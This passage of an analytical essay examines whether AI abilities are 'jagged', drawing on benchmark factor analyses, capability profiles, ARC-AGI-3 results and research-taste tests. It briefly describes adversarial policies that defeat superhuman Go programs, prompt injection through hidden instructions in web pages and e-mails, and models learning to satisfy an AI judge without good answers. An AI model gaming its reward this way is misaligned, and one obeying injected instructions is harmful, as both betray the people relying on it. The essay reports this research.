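The prediction doesn't follow from the lack of a scale. A system that scored 95, 75 and 70 on the three abilities in the table would beat both A and B under any non-negative weights, like the decathlete who wins all ten events. A superintelligence would outrank humans in the same way.

This defence works only for a limited list of abilities. Leike and Hutter prove that if we count every environment a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. For any behaviour, some possible environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. For example, no agent can beat one that always walks into walls in an environment that rewards only walking into walls. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it covers only domains of interest, and that environment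 isn't one. So we can compare agents without weighting the abilities, but someone still has to choose which abilities to include.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even humans don't have general intelligence. They say evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with modern chess programs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

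Yet they don't expect important gaps in AI's abilities to last. They propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do useful things that we can't. This is close to Bostrom's superintelligence, except that it allows time for learning. So someone can deny that general intelligence exists and still aim for a machine that exceeds humans at everything important.

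Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a better argument: machines and brains have different architectures. This makes an uneven profile likely, but whether a machine falls below the human level anywhere depends on how far ahead it is on average. Suppose its leads over humans in various abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units. If its average lead is 1 unit, it will be worse than humans at about 31 per cent of things. If the average lead rises to 6 units and the profile stays just as uneven, it will be worse at about one thing in 740.

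Gaps will last only if the spread grows along with the average or some abilities hardly improve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention limits in data and optimisation, which could have that effect. They don't show that these limits are permanent, and no argument about scales could.

### One number for many models

The case for a single quantity looks much stronger in the test results of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models, and there are benchmarks for mathematics, programming, science questions, common sense and much else. The research institute Epoch AI combines dozens of them into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that

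score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the actual scores.

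Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. They fitted their formula to scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it worked rather well, accounting for an average of 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors were similar across models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, and Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

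Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025, applies principal component analysis, the method psychologists use on people, to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, much as in human testing, and its largest benchmark weights were all positive. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The author had no name for this pattern until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

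In a later study, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. How a group of models ranks on a mathematics test therefore predicts their ranking at programming nearly as well as it predicts their ranking on another mathematics test.

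Other researchers have found even stronger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a first component that accounts for 90 per cent, although from only 19 models and five benchmarks. These figures make it harder to use test results to argue against the idea of general ability in machines.

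### Deep or contingent?

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability.

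Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, and the history of AI offers examples of each. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outdid specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be odd if a single ability determined performance in all of them, though training on one industry's tasks may help with others.

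In the deep world, the uniformity assumption is roughly true, and a machine far ahead at mathematics would soon be far ahead at everything. In the contingent world, somebody has to pay for each improvement, so abilities that nobody sells, tests or thinks of would lag. A machine could become far superhuman at research while staying mediocre at something no customer had asked for. Epoch sees no limit in principle to covering every ability this way, as long as the funding continues.

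### Why the correlations may mislead

Some of the correlation only reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models separated by years differ on almost any task, and one of the benchmarks in the study covers models from 2019 to 2025. Ranking those models is like giving a set of tests to a group that runs from toddlers to professors, where every test will produce nearly the same order. If you test only the professors, the order will depend on the subject, and a historian and a chemist may swap places.

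*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tries to correct for this by subtracting the score that a model's release date would predict. The first component's share then falls from 90 to 77 per cent, so time explains part of the general factor but far from all of it. The paper also argues that models have been specialising since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when the share dropped to 64 per cent on four benchmarks. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

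After removing the general factor from the scores, the paper also finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative. It treats this as a sign of specialisation underneath, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the factor would produce most of the negative correlation anyway. When five tests contribute almost equally to a component, the scores left after subtracting it must sum to nearly zero. That forces the average correlation to be close to −0.25, and the paper's average is −0.24.

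Differences in model size may also help explain the dominant factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of problems and found the same factor. It rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model that determine how large it is. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, five separate capabilities replaced the dominant factor. Kearns's claim that the general factor is illusory is a little strong, because size accounted for only about half of the variation in it, and the new method's advantage in predicting unseen results was not statistically significant.

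Even if the factor is only size, that doesn't rule out the deep world. What matters for superintelligence is whether developers can raise every ability by increasing one quantity, and size could be that quantity without being a mental capacity. Kearns's results suggest that size raises abilities unevenly. The three main capabilities all increased with size, but they started to rise at different points. Simple counting and parsing came first, then tasks that need some reasoning or recognition of sarcasm, and finally the ability to keep track of many steps, which was mostly confined to the largest models. So a model of any given size could be well past one threshold and far short of the next, even though size was driving all three capabilities.

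The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The ADeLe Team complain that Epoch's component analysis relied mostly on tests of reasoning and mathematics, and a general factor extracted from similar tests is bound to look strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own 75 per cent partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But Epoch suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make unusual abilities look less connected to the rest than they are.

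The most serious omission is tasks that every model fails. If all the models score zero on a task, their scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything and the task drops out of the analysis. In the robot trial where no model got any laundry into the washing machine, that task would have contributed nothing to a general factor. One component could therefore account for 90 per cent of the variance among models that all share the same glaring weakness.

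### More than one axis

The ADeLe Team prefer to choose the dimensions in advance. They define 18 capabilities, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various sciences, and rate how much of each a problem requires. They compare these ratings with a model's record to profile the model and predict whether it will solve a new problem. They tested the predictions on 15 models by pairing a problem the model had solved with one it had failed, and checking which had received the higher predicted chance of success. For unfamiliar kinds of task, it was the solved problem between 73 and 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This is useful, but the most advanced model tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and naming 18 capabilities doesn't show that they vary independently in machines.

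Unlike the other analyses, a four-axis version of Epoch's index, fitted at the end of August 2026, includes people. It treats groups such as average humans, skilled generalists and committees of experts as extra test-takers. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking of difficulty can produce both results. The four-axis version was also far better than a one-axis version at predicting scores that had been left out of the fit.

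On the axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models had passed every human group, though scores on its tests depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do science. On long computer tasks, the models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind human experts, and they would pass the top human performers by mid-2028 if the trend continued. The fourth axis consists of old question-and-answer tests that nobody has given to recent models, so it provides little information about them.

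These positions are uncertain. The fit used scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and it converged only with added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four runs out of ten gave a different answer, with the best models still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The fit also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But its main lesson doesn't depend on the models' exact positions. One number summarises the differences among language models fairly well, because developers build them in similar ways for similar purposes. It is much worse for comparing those models with people, which is the comparison the idea of superintelligence depends on.

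## How uneven are the strongest AI systems today?

Comparing models with people requires human scores on the same tests, and these are much scarcer than model scores. Most measurements of jaggedness therefore cover few tasks, old models, or both.

### What the jaggedness index leaves out

The index proposed by Morris and colleagues is the standard deviation of a model's capped leads over people, with each lead measured in human standard deviations. Their example uses two tests. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, people averaged 6.24 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.20, so its lead was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On the visual puzzles of the benchmark ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41 per cent, so its lead was (41 − 64.2) / 22.8, or −1.02.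 With only two tests, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two leads, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an index of 1.50. The same method gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 0.91.

The newer model did catch up on the puzzles. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had already got 13 of the 15 mathematics questions right, so its successor had little room to score higher, however much better at mathematics it was. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, even if it was barely good enough for the puzzles and could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. The cap has a similar effect, as System C's index of zero showed. The index will therefore tend to fall as models improve, whether or not their abilities become more even.

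The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from experts, unlike the puzzle baseline. Compared with ordinary adults, both Gemini models would probably reach a cap of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indices about 2.0 and 1.3.

### Profiles with more dimensions

*A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, scores AI systems in ten domains, with up to 10 points in each, where 10 is the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 points out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57. GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, and 9 for general knowledge. It got 7 for reasoning about new problems, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

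Between the two models, both now out of date, the score for mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and reasoning from 0 to 7, while speed, memory retrieval and memory storage did not change. Scores stop at 10, the human level, so the profile shows where a model falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them. GPT-5, for example, knew far more facts than any educated adult but could not score above 10 for knowledge.

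The 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues proposes comparing models with a proper sample of adults across ten faculties, but this has not yet been done. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), so a serious weakness in one of those four could easily go unmeasured.

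Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, have results for real models. They collected 19,535 test questions and had two language models rate how heavily each question draws on various capabilities, from 0 to 5. They then worked backwards from the right and wrong answers of six Google and OpenAI models to estimate how much of each capability the models had. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra point means coping with about 2.7 times the difficulty. These are the averages for the six models:

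| Capability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

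Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when nobody can see them, which babies acquire in about their first year. The accuracy column varies much less than the estimates, which make the models look brilliant at facts and worse than toddlers at object permanence. Most questions need several capabilities at once, and the large differences appear only when the statistical model tries to separate them, which was particularly difficult for object permanence. The figure for factual knowledge is an extrapolation, because no question in the set demanded level 5 of any capability. Level 4 in one capability is also not equivalent to level 4 in another, and no people took the test.

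The order of the capabilities is more reliable than the distances between them, because all six models had much the same strengths and weaknesses despite coming from two companies. The largest exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best model scored 2.37. Planning matters for most kinds of work. When Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which capabilities their main activities required, planning and factual knowledge were near the top for almost every activity. However, none of the six models is among the leaders of late 2026, and the weakness in planning, already much less severe in Gemini 3.1 Pro, may have shrunk further since.

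### The record in late 2026

We have to piece together a profile of the current leaders from separate results. The most spectacular are in mathematics. OpenAI's counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came weeks after AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted news of a Lean proof by way of Anthropic's Claude on 21 November but put off discussing it until the following week. In September, OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A post in *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, relays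 how the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent a year on the problem with a colleague and AI help of their own, heard about the proof from OpenAI.

AI models have done less well at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. This doesn't show that the models are below the human average, because Epoch's staff are not average adults.

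The strongest AI systems are still weak at physical tasks but are improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra got no laundry into the washing machine, but it scored 41 per cent on another robotics benchmark, Ember-0. Mowshowitz gives the previous record as 20 per cent.

Judgement about research is difficult to test because there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, wrote proposals for AI safety research. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and the researchers felt sure of them.

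The models then had to say which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5, the best of them, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did about as well as random guessing, although both were among the best at other kinds of work.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than a coin flip, and the test can't reliably rank the models. The human lead is probably real, but it is partly due to how the pairs were selected. The researchers' preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions, and the figure rose to 77 per cent partly because Baig and colleagues dropped the pairs that people were unsure about. A model that disagrees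 with the experts also isn't necessarily wrong about which project would succeed.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 did very little reasoning and could not search the web. Some of the model's trouble may also be superficial. On 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, it agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how well each one answered it and too little to the quality of the research.

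### A gap that closed in months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. R&D World gives the best score as 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6.

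It didn't last the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions they needed to finish each level. In one run, Astra needed fewer on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had predicted that machines would still need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. In November Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 per cent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) that this model used 64.1 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games.

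These near-perfect scores depended on software that was adapted to OpenAI's models and preserved a model's hidden reasoning between requests. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent. Preserving the reasoning made more difference than thinking time. On a low reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5 per cent in the standard setup and 98.0 per cent with its reasoning preserved. So at least part of the apparent weakness in learning new games was a weakness in memory, the general area in which GPT-5 had scored zero a year earlier.

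The score that belongs in a capability profile depends on whether the profile describes the model alone or the model with its tools. Morris and colleagues base their index on the model alone, although they think the combination would also be worth measuring. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, since that is what people will use. On their view the gap has closed, and engineers closed much of it without making the model smarter.

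ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which ordinary work often lacks. Two testers' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by 凤凰网, illustrate the difference. The model had just outdone the public at learning unfamiliar games, but Matt Shumer, a former chief executive of the AI company HyperWrite, found it basically unusable. The programmer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, although he admitted that it caught errors other models missed and sometimes found brilliant new solutions. These are only two people's impressions.

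### A gap that survived repair

Go programs have been far stronger than any human player since about 2017, but they have a different kind of gap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring, a mistake that a decent club player would avoid.

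People can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this type. In a 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, most of which had found another version of the same encirclement.

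A capability profile would not have revealed this weakness. It would give KataGo a single, very high score for Go, because the average opponent never builds the ring that defeats it. We know about the weakness only because somebody built a program to search for it. Few of the other abilities in which AI now exceeds people have been tested this way, so we should expect some of them to have similar weaknesses.

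### Checkable and open-ended tasks

One popular explanation for this unevenness is that AI does best where answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof in Lean or a win at ARC-AGI-3, but it can't verify that a research project is worth doing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a large and growing gap between the two types of task. They consider AI a transformative technology, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do.

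Go does not quite fit this account, because it is very easy to check who won a game, yet the programs still had a weakness that some opponents could exploit. Easy checking seems to help developers make a system very strong on average without making it reliable against every opponent.

Research is a better place to look for the gap, because it mixes checkable and open-ended work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can predict where a field will go. Six models received the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with the papers that scientists published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the real papers, with the largest gap in chances of success and the smallest in presentation.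 The models' most original ideas, the ones that no human paper shared, did worst, which is evidence against the theory that the models had found opportunities the scientists had missed.

AI systems have done better on other tests. *TasteVal* (2026) compares them with human experts on what it calls experimental research taste. According to analyses of such taste cited in Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. If that is right, at least one open-ended skill is improving very fast. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on TasteVal, but he suspects that the benchmark measures experimental design more than taste, and that some of the answers may have leaked to the model.

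Hall and Myers compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist, and found that the models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The test covers only one scholar in one field, but its results fit the others surprisingly well. Models do well on TasteVal, which may mainly reward good design, and poorly on TASTE, where they must decide which project is worth more. Designing a study is also open-ended, because a computer can't check a design the way it checks a proof. The models' weakness may therefore be narrower than Kapoor and colleagues suggest, and lie mostly in deciding what is worth doing.

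There is good evidence for a gap but only thin evidence that it is widening, which is much harder to establish. No common scale covers both a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and ten more points on TASTE, so the two kinds of progress can't be measured against each other. AI has certainly improved faster at mathematics in 2026 than at agreeing with safety researchers. But TASTE is too small to detect modest progress, and critics have the least trust in the tests that do find rapid progress in open-ended work.

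The question matters in practice because the early writers expected AI to remove its own weak spots by doing AI research, which requires good questions as well as good experiments. Owen (2026) answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Mowshowitz doubts that a lack of research taste will hold AI back, and he considers this bad news.

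## Would the weak spots disappear as AI improves?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected that an AI good at improving itself could acquire the abilities it lacked. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and make current lists of what AI cannot do irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how quickly engineers could expand the trials. The forecasters reply that a teenager can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They conclude that AI learns slowly because it needs far more examples than people do, and they see no reason why the ability to learn from fewer examples shouldn't improve like any other skill, or why it should stop improving at the human level.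 The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, but it does show that a fast learner doesn't need millions of miles of driving practice.

To repair a weak spot, somebody has to find it and be able to tell when it is gone. The games of ARC-AGI-3 met both conditions, and AI mastered them within months. The weakness in the Go program KataGo was just as well known, but every repair people tried failed, so knowing about a fault isn't always enough to fix it. An AI doing the research might do better than people did.

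Some gaps might close without deliberate repair, because reasoning learned in one field can help in another. A model that learns from mathematics to check each step of an argument may also become better at law. This kind of transfer should be common if one underlying ability drives most test scores, as in the deep reading of the benchmark data.

### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues for an extreme form of transfer: a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares this to Turing completeness, which a computer has if it can run any program given enough time and memory. A few simple operations are enough to make a machine Turing complete, but one that falls just short will never run every program. Ruthenis thinks people have a similar property because they can model anything that mathematics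 can describe. They handle complicated things by grouping the parts, for example by treating a crowd of traders as a market.

On this view, abilities can't be developed separately. Ruthenis thinks nobody could build an AI that could engineer nanotechnology but couldn't deceive, any more than one that could drive red cars but not blue ones.

The analogy is open to Kelly's objection that real machines have limited memory and time. Ruthenis partly allows for this, as he expects that a system may have to grow into its general intelligence, just as humans with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before building civilisations.

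In 2023 he believed that language models lacked the crucial property, general intelligence, and relied on a huge stock of learned patterns. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems while failing at much easier tasks, which is awkward for his view. Either the models now have general intelligence and it can coexist with large gaps, at least for a while, or they still lack it and a system can do historic intellectual work without it.

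Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more cautious about current models. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that GPT-5 reasons less generally than a human child. They suspect it compensates by memorising far more patterns, each shallower than the ones a child uses. They think closing the gap might take only more scale, or one new algorithm, or four, and that nobody knows which.

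They also distinguish two levels of advanced AI. A superhuman AI outperforms the most competent people across a wide range of difficult tasks, though top humans may still beat it at a few. People cannot compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. Like Bostrom's, this definition of superintelligence rules out important weak spots, but it doesn't imply that the period of uneven abilities before superintelligence will be short.

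The AI Futures Project also argues that any remaining gaps would hardly matter. Nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and anyone who denied this would make bad predictions about both. The shrew was presumably still better at catching insects, so a large enough lead can leave some exceptions while making them unimportant for most purposes.

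### Toner's four sources of unevenness

Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives four reasons why the exceptions might stay important for a long time. Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, first presented them in a conference talk.

She begins with tasks whose results are hard to check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works very well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can score the attempts. A business strategy, however, may take years to succeed or fail. Planning children's summer holidays around camps, dates and friends doesn't take much intellect, but it is hard to decide how to score a plan. Developers can use another model as a judge, but then the first model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even when it isn't a good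 answer.

Toner's next source of weak spots is context that is hard to put into text. She contrasts a programmer, who can paste a whole project into a model's input, with a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown. The colleague works with several clumsy websites and partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them. A human genius wouldn't know how to do that job on the first morning either, so the problem is a lack of access more than a lack of ability. An AI that spent a year in the office and remembered it could learn the job as the colleague did.

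The third source of weak spots is adversarial settings. An army's AI has opponents who want it to fail, unlike the AI that scientists use in the laboratory. Websites and e-mails can also contain hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, an attack called prompt injection. This source may well outlast the others, since attackers can use better AI too, as they did against the Go programs.

The last source of weak spots is physical work, which Toner thinks more mental work depends on than people assume. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his apparatus, finds that they don't quite work and builds others. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, but that advice would draw on decades of tinkering that no language model has done. AI could eventually get this experience through robots, but experiments on real materials take time however clever the experimenter is.

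Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that automated AI research may remove the unevenness, as some expect. She is mainly concerned with the period before then. It could resemble hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature predictably evens out but the swirls on the way are violent and hard to predict.

### What limited training effort implies

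Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to prove that uneven training produces uneven abilities. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and a single step may improve its programming a lot and its planning hardly at all. Shu and Wei divide the effort in each step among the abilities according to how strongly the step affects them, then add up each ability's effort over the whole of training. Their main theorem is

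J ≥ α² × Var(W) − K

J is the variance of the gains, which measures how much improvement differs between abilities. Var(W) is the variance of the effort totals, α is the smallest gain that a unit of effort can produce, and K is a correction that becomes small when the training steps are small. Suppose α is 1, programming receives 9 units of effort, and planning receives 1. The variance of the effort is 16, so if we ignore the correction, the two gains must differ by at least 8.

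The theorem assumes that abilities change smoothly as the parameters change, that no training step makes any ability worse, and that the gain from a unit of effort always lies between a fixed minimum and maximum.

These assumptions aren't quite enough to prove the theorem. Suppose that programming receives 2 units of effort early in training, when each unit adds 1 point, and planning receives 1 unit later, when each unit adds 2 points. Both abilities gain 2 points despite the unequal effort, which the theorem rules out. The proof works if training favours the same abilities throughout, or if a unit of effort always adds the same number of points.

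According to a related theorem, if the total effort is fixed, giving more to one ability reduces the gain that the theory guarantees for the rest. Shu and Wei acknowledge an exception for abilities that share underlying parts, where training one also improves the other. They also note that developers can add training aimed at a neglected ability. The theory therefore explains why gaps appear but doesn't show that they must last. Shu and Wei have not yet tested it on a real model.

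Extra effort helps only if the model has something to learn from. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some mental functions shape people's behaviour but leave too little trace in it for a model to learn them. Their examples include monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy when a plan fails, and coming up with a new explanation for observations. For example, a finished essay doesn't show when its author realised that the first draft wasn't working.

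When asked to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move, three leading models of late 2025 could program a working board but most often filled it with invalid positions. They could have checked the positions with chess software already available to them, but didn't.

Their better evidence comes from long tasks. To estimate how success declines as tasks get longer, they take the ratio of the task length a model completes half the time to the length it completes 80 per cent of the time. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute, a system would succeed 6 per cent of the time on tasks four times as long as those it completes half the time. On their fitted curves, the figure is about 17 per cent for models since GPT-4 and about 32 per cent for people, who are better at recovering from mistakes.

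That pattern barely changed between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. So a weakness can persist while performance improves, but it may not last forever, because a model that learns by trial and error can discover strategies that no human text describes. Mineault and colleagues concede that ordinary AI research may solve the problem before neuroscience can help. They also cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence that models adapt badly to unfamiliar rules, but results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened that example.

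### Above human level and still uneven

Even if every weakness relative to humans disappears, the unevenness can grow. Suppose that a system has two abilities, that human level is 100 for both, and that research improves faster than persuasion:

| Year | Research | Persuasion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 240 | 120 | 120 |

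From year 3 onwards, the system is at or above human level in both abilities, but the gap between them keeps growing. Research is twice as high as persuasion throughout, so unevenness measured as a ratio doesn't change. The system ends up with no weak spots, but its abilities are still uneven by either measure.

The system also spends two and a half years above human level in research and below it in persuasion. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that the gap between AI's best and worst performance has been growing, and concludes that by the time its worst performance reaches human level, its average will be far above that level. Anyone who waits for the last weakness to disappear before taking AI seriously will therefore be very late.

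### Can many specialists make one superintelligence?

A single system may not need to do everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, such as translating languages or designing machines. One of the services is developing new services, so when people need something the collection can't do, they can ask for a system that does it. The collection gradually approaches complete coverage. Drexler argues that it can therefore provide general ability at a superintelligent level without any single agent having that ability.

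Combining specialists can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose that a job has a chemistry step and a legal step. One specialist succeeds 99 per cent of the time at the chemistry step and 50 per cent at the legal step, and the other has the opposite strengths. Either specialist alone completes the job about half the time, and together they complete it 98 per cent of the time. But a coordinator has to assign the steps, and if it chooses the right specialist only 80 per cent of the time, the success rate falls to about 80 per cent. Coey, who uses similar arithmetic for teams of people and AI, notes that some messy jobs don't divide neatly into steps.

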